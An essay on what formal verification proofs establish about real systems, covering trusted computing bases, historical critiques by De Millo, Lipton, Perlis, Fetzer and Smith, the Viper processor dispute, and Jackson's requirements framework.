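# Do Proofs About Models Hold in the World? The Gap Between Formal Verification and Reality

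## What a verification proof establishes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with a computer checking every step, to show that a program or machine meets a precise written specification. The idea took shape in the late 1960s. Engineers have since proved theorems about compilers, operating-system kernels, microprocessors and cryptographic libraries, and some of the verified code now runs in Firefox and Linux.

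A verification proof concerns a model, which is a mathematical description of the program, the computer that will run it and sometimes the surroundings. The program itself runs on a physical device, in a place that the model describes only in part. If the device differs from the model at a point that matters, it can fail even though the proof is correct. This objection has been raised for most of the method's history. Avra Cohn drew the same lesson in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* from her work on Viper, a microprocessor that researchers at the British defence ministry designed for safety-critical uses. She argued that logic applies neither to a chip nor to an intention, and that a verifier can only relate "a pair of models which bear an uncheckable and possibly imperfect relation" to the design that people had in mind and to the chip.

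### A small proof

Tony Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced the Hoare triple, now written {P} C {Q}. It means that if the assertion P, the precondition, is true before the program C starts, then the assertion Q, the postcondition, is true when C finishes. The triple does not guarantee that C finishes.

For example, a controller for a valve between a high-pressure tank and a weaker pipe should open the valve only when the pressure is low enough for the pipe.

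```
open := 0
if reading < limit then
    open := 1
```

The precondition is "true", since the routine should work from any starting point. The postcondition Q is "if open = 1, then reading < limit". The proof takes four steps.

1. {reading < limit} open := 1 {Q}. By Hoare's axiom of assignment, whatever is to be true of a variable after an assignment must be true beforehand of the value it receives. Put 1 in place of "open" in Q, and what remains is "if 1 = 1, then reading < limit", which amounts to "reading < limit".
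2. {open = 0} if reading < limit then open := 1 {Q}. Either the test succeeds and step 1 applies, or it fails and "open" keeps the value 0, in which case Q is true because its "if" part is false.
3. {true} open := 0 {open = 0}. The axiom of assignment again: the only thing that has to be true beforehand is 0 = 0.
4. {true} C {Q}. Step 3 ends with the condition from which step 2 starts, and Hoare's rule of composition joins them.

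The theorem covers every reading and every limit. If each is a 32-bit number, a tester would need 2⁶⁴ runs, about 18 billion billion, to establish the same thing. Attempts at larger proofs of the same general kind have exposed real mistakes. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that a short function in an encryption program reports whether two lists of numbers are equal. The function could report different lists as equal because the programmer had shifted a value by 8 places where 16 were necessary.

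### From the program to the pipe

The four steps establish a relation between the values of three variables. For the pipe to be safe, several other conditions must hold, and any of them could fail even if the proof has no errors. The program that checked the proof has to accept only valid proofs. The compiler that translates the three lines into machine instructions and the processor that executes them have to follow the model of the language. The reading has to equal the pressure in the tank, and the limit has to be a pressure that the pipe can bear. Nothing else, such as a second controller on the same actuator or a worker with a wrench, may move the valve.

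Real projects also list their assumptions. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the program at the core of a computer that controls memory and keeps other programs apart. Its developers have proved that its C code meets a specification, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states the assumptions behind that proof. This list and the valve example together show four places where a proof and the world can differ.

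| What must hold for the valve | Where the gap lies | Nearest assumption for seL4 |
|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | Proof and tools | The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checks this proof correctly, and its logic is consistent |
| Compiler and processor match the model of the language | Model of the machine | The hardware works as the formal model predicts; about 340 lines of ARM assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are right |
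| The reading equals the pressure | Model of the surroundings | The hardware runs within its operating conditions |
| Nothing else moves the valve | Model of the surroundings | No other device overwrites the kernel's memory |
| The limit is the safe one | Specification against what people want | Not on the list |

The trusted base of a proof is everything unproved that must be right for the proof to count. According to the survey *QED at Large* (2020), Rushby introduced the idea in computer security in 1981. In that setting, the whole system is secure if a small set of components behaves as expected, so the other components don't need to be trusted.

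Of all the assumptions behind a verification proof, the correctness of the proof checker probably deserves the least worry, though it attracts a good deal. Proof assistants such as Coq (now called Rocq), Lean and Isabelle rely on a small core program that checks each step of the finished proof, so it makes no difference how anyone found the proof. The core can still have bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, quote an estimate that one critical bug a year has been found in Coq on average. One bug in a fast evaluator attached to Coq let a user who defined a data type with more than 255 cases prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Monniaux and Boulmé nonetheless think it highly unlikely that such a bug would let a wrong compiler through, because someone would have to trigger it by accident without readers of the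 source noticing, and the resulting error would have to be rare enough to escape testing. The seL4 developers likewise advise anyone worried about their proof to worry about the other assumptions.

A larger assumption is the model of the machine. Hoare wrote that a proof is useful provided that the implementation of the language conforms to the axioms used in the proof. His example was arithmetic. Computers represent a finite range of numbers, and machines differ in what they do beyond it. On a toy machine with only the numbers 0 to 3, the sum 3 + 1 may have no result, come out as 3 or wrap round to 0. Suppose the valve routine added 1 to each reading to correct for a sensor that reads low. On a machine that wraps round, the highest possible reading would become 0 and the valve would open, even though a proof using the ordinary laws of whole numbers had ruled this out. Memory can also invalidate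 a proof, because the axiom of assignment fails when two names refer to the same memory cell. If "open" and "reading" shared a cell, the first line would overwrite the reading with 0 and the valve would open at any pressure.

Further proofs can close part of this gap. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that, if it compiles a program and the program never does anything C leaves undefined, the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source. It is used in TELEPERM XS, a platform for safety control in nuclear plants and a close industrial relative of the valve controller. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes how the platform's engineers translate C code with CompCert and avoid every compiler extension that lacks a proof. They still treat CompCert's proof as limited by its trusted base. According to Monniaux and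 Boulmé, that base includes the tool that converts CompCert from Coq into OCaml, the OCaml compiler, and the mathematical descriptions of C and of the target assembly language.

Hoare expected that proofs about the compiler and the circuits would one day leave confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". The verification of Viper fell short of this. The most detailed model that Cohn worked with left out gate layout, electrical effects and timing, where she thought unsuspected errors were especially likely. The manufactured chips also lacked some mistakes that the verification found in the more abstract models, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different design documents, so those parts of the models did not describe the chips that were built. The seL4 developers say that one of their own assumptions is false. Their hardware model omits some of the channels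 through which secrets can leak, so their proof of confidentiality does not cover leaks through timing.

Engineers try to build a processor that matches its model, but nobody builds the processor's surroundings to match a model. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania correctly opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, then stuck open. Control room instruments indicated that it was closed. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the staff did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam, and they took steps that uncovered the core, which partly melted. A proof that some controller had set its variable to "closed" at the right moment could have been correct even though the valve was open.

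A system with accurate sensors can still fail if its model omits something they detect. On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet attack. The radar was receiving real echoes, but they came from the moon, which had risen. The designers had not foreseen this possibility. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that a proof of the warning system would not have prevented the alarm.

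The specification itself can still be wrong. If an engineer typed 21 bar for a pipe that can stand 12, the theorem about the valve would still hold, but the pipe would burst. The postcondition is also weaker than it looks, because the one-line program "open := 0" satisfies it without ever opening the valve. Smith describes how intentions lose content as they are turned into code. In his example, the people want peace, the president takes that to mean a strong defence, and several steps later a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four on a wire. If a correct program is one that does what someone intended, it is unclear whose intention counts.

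Milder versions are common. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025) describes a routine that pads text to a given width. Programmers proved that the output contains the right number of characters, but a Hebrew letter with vowel signs can count as several characters, which makes the text too narrow on screen. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) gives a rough idea of frequency from HACL*, a verified cryptographic library that Bhargavan worked on. In nine years of use, the team twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the small amount of unverified C code around the verified part.

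People can narrow this last gap, mostly by means other than proof. Ho and colleagues transcribe a published cryptographic standard into Lean almost line by line, so that a reader can compare the two texts, and then run the official test cases on the result. They also prove properties that any sensible version must have, such as that decryption undoes encryption. The seL4 team also tests its verified code, partly to confirm that the kernel's interface is what people intended, Gerwin Klein told Paulson (*The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*).

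Some errors fit more than one of the four places. Programmers once proved a standard search routine correct for whole numbers of unlimited size, but it failed on real machines when a sum grew too large. Computer Things classifies this as a wrong property and notes that it could also be called a wrong assumption. In the valve example, an arithmetic error belongs to the model of the machine. The classification is still useful because the remedies differ. A better checker, for example, would not fix a stuck valve.

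### Allowing for ignorance

Instead of assuming that the reading equals the pressure, a verifier can make the weaker assumption that the two differ by at most 0.5 bar. This model is nondeterministic, meaning it allows many possible readings for each pressure without assigning them probabilities, and the proof has to cover them all. With a limit of 12 bar, a reading below the limit implies a true pressure below 12.5 bar, so a pipe that can withstand 13 bar is safe whatever the sensor's error within that range.

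A method is sound if whatever it proves is true of the thing it describes. A model is a sound over-approximation if it allows at least every behaviour the real system can show, so any property that holds for all the model's behaviours also holds for the real ones. Patrick Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* contrasts this with testing, which examines a subset of the possible executions and may miss an error. Verification with a sound abstraction examines a superset, so it misses no errors but can raise false alarms. Suppose the pipe could withstand only 12.3 bar. The proof would fail because the model allows 12.5 bar, but the valve would still be safe if the sensor were never wrong by more than 0.1 bar.

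One can prove that Cousot's abstraction is a superset of a program's executions because those executions are themselves a mathematical object, the set of everything the program can do according to the definition of its language. No such proof is available for the claim that a band of 0.5 bar contains everything a corroded sensor will ever do, which people have to support by measuring sensors. The disagreements about formal verification are largely about claims of this second sort, and about how much anyone can do to secure them.

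What a proof establishes matters more now because AI has made proofs much faster to produce. Ho and colleagues initially needed about six months to verify one layer of an encryption algorithm. An AI agent now takes about a week, plus a few days of human review, to formalise, implement and verify another entire algorithm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes resting the safety of AI systems on quantitative guarantees that a verifier produces relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how an AI's outputs affect the world.

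Some critics hold that nobody can prove a running program correct, however carefully they try. Requirements engineers reply that a proof holds to the extent that its written assumptions do, and reliability statisticians would quantify the remaining doubt. Some people who want guarantees for AI rely on a deliberately cautious model of the world, while others rely on fundamental physics. Current sceptics expect the models to fail in the situations where AI is most dangerous.

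## The view that a running program cannot be proved correct

The critics of the 1970s and 1980s were responding to the promise that proofs could make programs trustworthy. People had proved small programs correct since the 1940s. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, dates one such proof by Alan Turing to 1948. In 1969 Hoare proposed proving the program correct, then the compiler, then the circuits, until people could trust a program's results as far as they trusted the electronics. He thought this would be worthwhile because testing often took more than half the time on a programming project, and an undetected error could destroy a spacecraft or an aeroplane, or start a world war.

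Hoare began the same paper with a stronger claim, that programming is an exact science because "purely deductive reasoning" from a program's text can in principle reveal all the consequences of running it in any given environment. The two claims do not fit together well, since nobody can deduce from a program's text whether the electronics will fail. Much of the angry debate that followed arose because critics mostly attacked the stronger claim while defenders of verification mostly relied on the weaker one.

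Hoare (2009) recalled in *Retrospective* that he also wanted the axioms to be strong enough for programmers to write correct programs, yet weak enough to suit widely different hardware.

### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis published the first well-known attack on program verification, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, in *Communications of the ACM* in 1979. They argued that verifiers had misunderstood the mathematics they wanted to imitate.

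De Millo and colleagues argue that a proof does little by itself to make a theorem believable. In 1879 Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw. An American group and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object, exchanged proofs, and could not find the mistake in either. The Japanese group reconsidered only after a third group had sided with the Americans. De Millo and colleagues think a theorem becomes credible through what people do with it afterwards, and that people find the errors along the way. Its author explains it to colleagues and referees read it. Other mathematicians restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other fields, and engineers build things that depend on it.

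They argued that nobody will do this for the verification of a program, because verifications are long and dull. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line package into an automatic verifier and returns hours later to a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". Because nobody will read the proof, nobody will simplify it, reuse it or catch a mistake in it, and the programmer can only believe the message blindly or not at all.

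De Millo and colleagues also thought it would be dangerous to believe that a program had been proved correct. People tend to remove safeguards once they are sure a structure cannot fail, so the damage is enormous when it does. They called this the Titanic effect and already saw signs of it in Euclid, a language meant for verified programs. Its designers had made no special provision for handling exceptions because run-time errors "should not occur in verified programs".

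Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of proving programs, had replied to an earlier version from a 1977 conference. In *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*, he called the suggestion that each line of program needs 66 lines of proof a caricature. He was defending proofs that people read. He said that scientists in the field did exchange and criticise one another's proofs, and that part of a mathematician's job is to find an argument short enough to follow.

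Proofs that running programs are correct do exist. In *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (Communications of the ACM, 1979), W. D. Maurer, who taught verification at George Washington University, described a colleague who could not see how to prove that a certain sorting program ever stops. The program sorts 100 numbers by moving an index I along the list. Whenever two neighbours are in the wrong order, it swaps them and steps back, so I can go down as well as up. Maurer's proof uses U, the number of pairs in the list that are out of order, whether or not they are neighbours. The quantity 2U − I + 99 falls on every pass through the loop, and it cannot fall forever, so the program must stop.

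- If the program makes no swap, I rises by 1 and U stays the same, so the quantity falls by 1.
- If it swaps and steps back, U and I each fall by 1, so the quantity falls by 1.
- If it swaps at the very start of the list, where it cannot step back, U falls by 1 and I rises by 1, so the quantity falls by 3.

Since I is at most 99 whenever the loop begins again, the quantity is never negative at that point. A whole number cannot keep decreasing forever without becoming negative, so the program must stop. Maurer drove back to tell his colleague.

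De Millo, Lipton and Perlis replied in the same exchange that this proved their point. Maurer had mulled over eleven lines because they were compact and interesting, they said, and would not have done the same for a report writer in a company's accounting package. They were right about that. People share proofs about algorithms much as they share other mathematics, but very few would read a proof about a payroll system for pleasure.

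A better reply is that a program's proof does not need human readers. Maurer compared a verifier with a compiler. Nobody reads the machine code that a compiler produces, and programmers come to trust the compiler. The question of who verifies the verifier came up in another letter in Communications of the ACM, and the small proof-checking cores of modern proof assistants have since answered it to most people's satisfaction. Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, reread the 1979 article forty years on. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, agreed that formal proofs of programs are impenetrable but doubted that this matters much. He sided with Leslie Lamport, who had come to think that mathematicians are the ones who do not always check proofs very well.

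The examples that De Millo and colleagues chose support Lamport here. Expert readers accepted Kempe's proof for eleven years, but a checker that required every step would have rejected it. A reader is still indispensable, but only for judging whether the theorem states what people wanted. The work therefore moves from the proof to the statement, and how much work this saves depends on the statement. Joshua Turner pointed out in a letter in Communications of the ACM that a machine-readable specification is a kind of program, about as long as the one under test and open to the same mistakes.

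Some of De Millo and colleagues' predictions were wrong. They believed it was basically impossible to verify any system large and flexible enough for real work, but people have since verified a C compiler and an operating-system kernel. They also saw "no reason to believe" that a big verification could be the sum of many small ones, but Maurer explained in 1979 why it could. Each subroutine has an entry condition and an exit condition, and the proof of the main program uses only these conditions. A program with n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs, and a programmer who rewrites one subroutine has to redo only its proof, as long as its conditions stay the same.

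Their complaint about the first step has lasted better. Requirements start out informal and specifications are formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal. De Millo and colleagues said they were distressed to learn that anyone disputed this. Maurer conceded the point, writing that most people in the field, himself included, had long thought otherwise, but that their view had been obsolete for at least two years. We can prove that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is what the users want, and in practice most bugs arise because it isn't.

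Another correspondent, Richard Hill, cited a survey of 69 data-processing departments, which spent 48 per cent of their staff hours maintaining and enhancing programs. Only 17 per cent of that time went on emergency fixes and routine debugging, while 60 per cent went on enhancements for users, better documentation and faster code. Hill took this to suggest that misjudged needs take up more staff time than bugs do. The figures only partly support him, since a user who asks for a new feature has not necessarily found a mistake in the old specification.

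De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also asked for evidence. If a proof can raise confidence without being perfect, they wrote in their reply to the letters, somebody should show that it does so better than ordinary testing, and so far the only witnesses were the verifiers. In 1979 that was fair. Hoare himself later published a paper called *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*

De Millo and Lipton have not given up their position. In *A Polemical Overreach* (2019), Lipton wrote that when Harry Lewis chose their paper with Perlis for a collection of classic papers he was editing, a colleague of Lewis objected to its tone. In 2021 De Millo and Lipton took part in an online debate on the subject, moderated by Lewis. Computational Complexity's *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021) notes that all three men agreed with one another.

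### Fetzer's argument

The 1979 objection would lose most of its force if proofs of programs became short and pretty, or if people no longer needed to read them. James Fetzer, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota in Duluth, raised an objection that would remain however good the proofs became. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, Fetzer (1988) concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

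1. An algorithm is an abstract, logical structure, and deduction can establish conclusively what an abstract structure does.
2. A program running on a computer is a causal process in a physical machine.
3. People can learn what a physical process will do only from experience, and experience never gives certainty.
4. So no deduction can establish conclusively what a running program will do.

The proof about the valve in the previous section holds for any machine that obeys Hoare's axioms. Adding the premise "this chip obeys the axioms" makes the conclusion apply to the chip, but only experience with chips supports that premise. In his reply to critics in *Editorial Process Verification* (Communications of the ACM, 1989), Fetzer called the first kind of proof absolute verification and the second relative verification. Only absolute verification is conclusive, and it does not apply to physical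 systems.

That reply answered a letter from ten verification researchers, among them David Gries and Nancy Leveson, who had called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They wrote that Fetzer had refuted a position no one held, because nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee about a program running on hardware. Fetzer replied that Hoare held it. The editor, Peter Denning, defended his decision to publish, saying that four computer scientists had reviewed the article and Fetzer had revised it four times.

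Charlie Martin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued with Fetzer on the discussion network Usenet in a thread that began with Fetzer's *What's Right and Wrong About Charles Martin's Position* (1990). Martin quoted two books that had made much the same point as Fetzer before 1988. In one of them, Donald Good listed ways a proved program could still surprise its users, including an incomplete specification, a false lemma and a faulty compiler or machine, and concluded that the mathematical approach "offers no absolutes". But Martin also reported that Hoare had said in print that a proved program needs no tests, which Martin thought was folly. So at least one eminent person held a view close to the one Fetzer attacked, and specialists already knew what was wrong with it.

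Ladkin thought that a few lines could refute Fetzer's argument. He argued that "correct" always means correct with respect to some specification, so a proof compares a program with a statement of what someone wants. If the specification is "P or not P", where P is any sentence, then every program satisfies it, including one running on real hardware, and the proof takes a line or two of logic. So at least some running programs can be verified, and Ladkin held that Fetzer went wrong by leaving specifications out.

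This refutes the sweeping form of the conclusion, but it is of little use, because "P or not P" is satisfied whatever the machine does, even if it catches fire. If a specification forbids some behaviour, a physical device might still show it, and logic cannot rule that out. Graydon (2014), in *Scalability of Formal Methods*, made a similar reply to Ladkin on a mailing list for safety engineers. He wanted to know what his software would cause real chips to do, whereas a proof establishes what the software means under an idealised account of the language. He thought proofs useful provided that tests cover the rest, and said he had met several people who believed there was no such gap.

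The relational view of correctness is also useful because it shows that, like "is Leeds north?", the question "has anyone proved this program correct?" is incomplete. The answer depends on the specification and the model of the machine.

Probably the best reply comes from the logician Jon Barwise, whose *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) places the dispute within a much older puzzle about how mathematics can apply to the physical world at all. If there can be no mathematical truths about physical objects, then verification is impossible, and so is every other use of mathematics in science and engineering. Since people do use mathematics to build things, whatever makes that possible should make verification possible too.

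Barwise described two ways to apply mathematics to the world. One can state axioms that seem true of the thing itself, as Euclid did for lines and triangles. More often, one builds a model out of mathematical objects that are already well understood, such as numbers or sets, and proves theorems about the model. Either way, the theorem holds of the world if the axioms are true or the model fits closely enough, and there is usually no mathematical proof that this condition is met. People may instead rely on having built the thing themselves and knowing how it works, or on having used the model many times and seen its predictions come out right. Barwise thought this could give justified true belief, though not certainty, and that models of computers were better supported than most.

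Barwise also named the Fallacy of Identification, the failure to distinguish a mathematical model from the thing it models. Mathematicians working on a proof have to think of the two as one, because their intuitions about the thing guide the search for theorems. They commit the fallacy if they forget to separate the two afterwards. Barwise thought that Fetzer saw this distinction clearly and that Fetzer's opponents often did not.

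Three of those opponents, William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young, worked for Computational Logic, a verification company in Texas. According to Barwise, they granted that a physical AND gate does not always behave like the corresponding function in logic, but held that the difference is too small to matter. They argued that denying any useful relation between the two would mean denying that physical science is possible, and they regarded verification as a physical science whose aim is highly accurate prediction. Their colleague J Moore had claimed that if the gates of a verified system behave as modeled, the system behaves as specified. Fetzer quoted this and sarcastically called it welcome news for the makers of sports cars and cruise missiles. Martin replied that an engine maker could say the same of an engine and its components.

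A small error in a model can matter much more for a program than for an engine. Barwise wrote that if the axioms are only nearly true, the conclusions will still be close to the facts, provided that the world is "continuous enough". A beam under load usually meets this condition, so a small error in the stiffness of the steel gives a small error in the sag. Programs do not meet it, and De Millo and colleagues had stressed that changing a single bit can wreck a program in ways that nobody can predict. The wrap-round error in the valve example affects only one reading out of billions, but that reading opens the valve at the highest pressure. So a model of a digital machine has to be exactly right at the level of detail that the proof uses. Chip designers try to ensure this with circuits that push every voltage towards one of two values before small errors can build up. Their work, more than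 any general fact about applied mathematics, is why the step from gate to logic is so often safe.

Discontinuity is as much a problem for testing as for proof. Paulson points out that a driver who takes a car out for an hour learns roughly how it will behave on a steep hill or in bad weather, whereas a computer system is more like a car that drives beautifully and explodes if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it. He thinks Fetzer's argument counts only against the claim that verification makes testing unnecessary. The seL4 developers do not claim this. They test the code that their proof assumes is correct, the configurations that it does not cover, the kernel's speed, and how the kernel works with other software.

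Two other computer scientists, John Dobson and Brian Randell, tried to put the dispute into perspective at the editor's invitation. According to Barwise, they blamed the verifiers for overselling their work and Fetzer for confusing the reason why something is so with a reason for believing it. In their view, a proof is evidence that the program will run correctly, because it rules out certain kinds of error, and was never meant to be more than that.

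The core of Fetzer's argument still holds. A proof about a running program is conditional, and only experience can support its conditions. By 1990 hardly anyone in the dispute denied this, and Fetzer wrote that he had always allowed for verification as a branch of applied mathematics, which is how Barwise saw it. But Bevier, Smith and Young summarized Fetzer as also concluding that there is little to gain, and much to lose, from trying to guarantee programs when no guarantees exist, and Fetzer called their summary perfectly reasonable. That further conclusion fails because it judges verification by a standard of certainty that no engineering method meets.

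The argument is also too coarse to settle practical questions. It classes the claim that a processor adds correctly as empirical, along with the claim that a corroded sensor reads accurately, although billions of additions a second support the first. An engineer deciding what to test needs to know which claim is more likely to be false, and Fetzer's distinction doesn't help with that.

### No theory of the model and the world

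Three years before Fetzer, the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith published a different argument in *The Limits of Correctness*, which he wrote for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. The paper is about the systems that might start such a war. Fetzer questioned whether the machine will do what the model says, while Smith was concerned with cases in which it does exactly that and the result is still a disaster.

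Smith distinguished between a program, a model and the world. When programmers write a program to deliver milk, they first model the town as a set of shops joined by roads of known length. The specification might say that the van should visit every shop by the shortest route, and the program gives the sequence of turns. A proof can establish that the turns meet the specification, because the program and the specification both describe the same simplified town, but neither accounts for a flooded road. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to call such proofs "proofs of relative consistency" instead of "proofs of correctness".

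Logicians have a rich theory of how descriptions relate to models, but Smith's central claim was that nobody has a theory of how models relate to the world. Every model leaves out almost everything, and would be useless otherwise. Yet a computer that controls something acts on the real thing, including the details the model omits.

The false alarm that the moon set off at Thule in 1960 shows why this differs from Fetzer's point. As far as anyone knows, the radar and computers did what their designers intended, so even perfect knowledge of the electronics would not have helped. Most tests would not have helped either, because the people who forgot the moon would also have chosen the test cases.

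Barwise offered the beginnings of an answer to Smith. He wrote that a good model is one whose crucial features match corresponding features of the world in normal circumstances, and that people can gather evidence of the match. This is sensible advice, but it depends on knowing which features are crucial and which circumstances are normal. The people at Thule had not thought of the moon before the alarm, so they could not have counted it as either a crucial feature or an abnormal circumstance. People need to know the world quite well already, independently of the model, to say which features are crucial.

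People can know something about particular cases without the general theory that Smith found lacking. Sailors had good charts long before anyone could say in general what makes a map accurate, and engineers who list their assumptions about the sky at least give a colleague the chance to ask about the moon. Smith did establish that no further proof about the program would have supplied the missing information, which had to come from someone who knew something about radar and the sky.

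### The case of Viper

The disagreement over what a proof covers eventually reached the courts in a dispute over the Viper processor. Engineers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defence ministry laboratory, intended from the start to verify Viper, so they kept it simple and described it at several levels. The top level specifies what each instruction does. Below it are a model of the main steps in carrying out an instruction, a model of the blocks of circuitry, and finally the logic gates.

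Avra Cohn, at Cambridge, used the proof assistant HOL to work on the upper levels. She completed a proof that the model of the main steps agrees with the top-level specification, and part of a corresponding proof for the block model. To connect the blocks with the gates, the laboratory relied on simulation, using test patterns its engineers chose to cover every case that mattered. No theorem was about the physical chips at the lowest level.

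Cohn held that a verifier can relate only one model to another. If so, "verified" means little until someone says which two descriptions the proof connects and how much of the proof has been completed. Viper's promoters were less careful, advertising it as the first commercially available microprocessor with a formal specification and a proof that the chip conformed to it. Cohn warned in 1989 that if people took such claims to mean that the design could not fail, the results in a safety-critical system could be catastrophic.

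Both sides of the Fetzer dispute claimed Cohn as an ally. The ten researchers who opposed Fetzer recommended her report on Viper to readers who wanted to see what verification was really like. In the same pages of Communications of the ACM, Fetzer praised her forthcoming paper for its sensitivity to the issues he had raised, and admitted he was surprised that she was one of three Cambridge scholars who had written in to reject his analysis. Her position was consistent, because she objected to particular people saying they had proved more than they had and did not claim that verification is impossible in principle. For that reason, her Cambridge colleague Paulson considers her critique better argued than Fetzer's.

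In 1991 Charter Technologies, a small English firm that had licensed Viper technology from the ministry, sued, alleging among other things that the ministry had misrepresented how much it had proved about the design. The ministry contested the claim, and Charter went into liquidation before the court could hear the case. A review for NASA, also from Computational Logic, found mechanical proofs that some levels of the description agreed, but found that the formal verification had never been completed.

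Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh, tells the story in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), a history of computer-assisted proof. In 1987 he and two colleagues had predicted that a dispute about the nature of proof would end up in court. In his account, the two sides meant different things by "proof". To some people a proof is an argument that convinces competent mathematicians, and the laboratory's mixture of hand proof, machine proof and exhaustive checking might well qualify. To others it is a complete chain of formal steps that a machine can check, and by that standard Viper had only part of one. The same disagreement had divided De Millo, Lipton and Perlis from the verifiers in 1979, but now money depended on it. A ruling for either side would have settled only what the ministry had shown about its drawings. Charter's customers would still have needed evidence from inspection and testing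 that the chips matched the drawings.

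## The view that a proof holds as far as its written assumptions do

If Fetzer is right that only experience can support the premises that connect a proof to a running system, somebody has to work out what those premises are and who has the relevant experience. Requirements engineers, who study what a system should do before anyone builds it, answered that the premises should be written down beside the proof. Michael Jackson, a British software consultant, gave the idea its best-known form in "The World and the Machine", a keynote lecture in Seattle in 1995. He and Pamela Zave, a researcher at AT&T, refined it in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). In 2000 they and Carl and Elsa Gunter published a reference model that states the idea in formal logic.

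Dijkstra recommended treating a specification as a firewall between computer scientists, who prove that the program meets it, and other people, who decide whether it describes a program worth having. Jackson argued against this division of labour. In *What can we expect from program verification* (2006), he granted that it works when the subject matter is mathematical, as when a program finds the smallest convex shape around a set of points. But developers of a traffic-light controller or a storm-surge barrier have to describe part of the physical world, and he thought any formal description of it was bound to be imperfect. In *Engineering and Software Engineering* he called that part of the world the developers' true product. A radiotherapy system succeeds if patients receive the prescribed dose in the prescribed place, which nobody can determine by examining the software alone.

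### What the world and the machine share

Jackson calls a computer with its program "the machine", and the part of reality where people will judge the results "the world" or "the environment". Both contain phenomena, which are events and states. His usual example, developed at length in *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997), is a lift. A passenger giving up waiting and taking the stairs is an event only in the world, and the position of a disk drive's heads belongs only to the machine. A few phenomena belong to both. When the lift's motor switches on, a single event takes place in the program and in the motor switch, and a sensor in the shaft shares its state with a bit in the computer's memory. The machine controls the motor event, and the world controls the sensor's state.

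Customers mostly care about things the program has no direct access to, such as whether the elevator car comes to their floor. The program can only switch the motor and read the sensors, and it depends on the motor, cables and sensors to connect those signals with the car.

Jackson therefore separates two kinds of statement, named after grammatical moods. Indicative statements describe how the world is, whatever the machine does, and optative statements describe how people want it to be. The two are easy to confuse in ordinary prose. "The doors stay shut while the car is moving" may describe a mechanical lock that already exists, or it may be an instruction to the programmer. If the engineers mean it as an instruction and the programmers read it as a description, neither group will make sure the doors stay shut.

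He can then define the three things that developers have to write. A requirement, R, is an optative statement about the world. The domain assumptions, W, are indicative statements about the world. A specification, S, is an optative statement about the phenomena that the machine shares with the world. The developers have done their job if

W, S ⊢ R

where the sign ⊢ means that one can deduce what is on its right from what is on its left. (Jackson's 1997 paper has E, for environment, where others have W.) Jackson's figures for the lift give a complete example. Suppose that R is "a rising car stops within half an inch of the floor that the passenger asked for".

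1. S: when the sensor for that floor comes on, the machine switches the motor off at once.
2. W: the sensor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it. A rising car therefore turns it on at 8.25 inches below.
3. W: if the motor switches off while the car is rising, the car goes up another 8 inches and halts.
4. So the car halts 0.25 inches below the floor, and R is true.

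If the brake wears until the car coasts 9 inches, the car will halt three-quarters of an inch too high. The program will still meet S and the deduction will still be valid, but the third line will be false. A lift mechanic can discover that with a ruler, without knowing any logic.

Jackson insisted that ⊢ stands for a deduction. If engineers only asserted "if W and S are true, then R is true", they would be adding another claim about lifts, which could be false. With a deduction, they have to put everything they know about lifts into W, where people can see it.

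Some requirements fail this test regardless of the program. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. A conventional lift cannot detect which passenger pressed which button, so no S can guarantee this. The customer has to buy different equipment or give up the requirement.

The words in W also need a connection to the world. Zave and Jackson call this a designation. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, following their paper, defines a designation as an informal description of what a formal term refers to in the environment. Jackson warns that familiar nouns can make bad terms. An airline's software might refer to "flights", but people may disagree about whether a cancelled flight is a flight, and until someone decides, a theorem about flights means little.

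### Why the assumptions must be consistent

If W and S together contain a contradiction, the scheme gives a worthless result, because any statement follows from them. Suppose an engineer adds the line "the car does not always halt after 8 inches" to the lift's assumptions and forgets to delete the old line saying that it does. The engineer can then prove, for example, that the car stops level with the floor even if the motor never switches off.

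1. The car always halts after 8 inches. So either the car always halts after 8 inches or Q is true.
2. The car does not always halt after 8 inches.
3. So Q is true.

Every program now passes, and a proof checker will accept each proof because each step is valid. The contradiction can also be harder to see when each statement is reasonable by itself. For instance, S might require the motor to run for ten seconds while W includes a safety cut-out that stops it after five.

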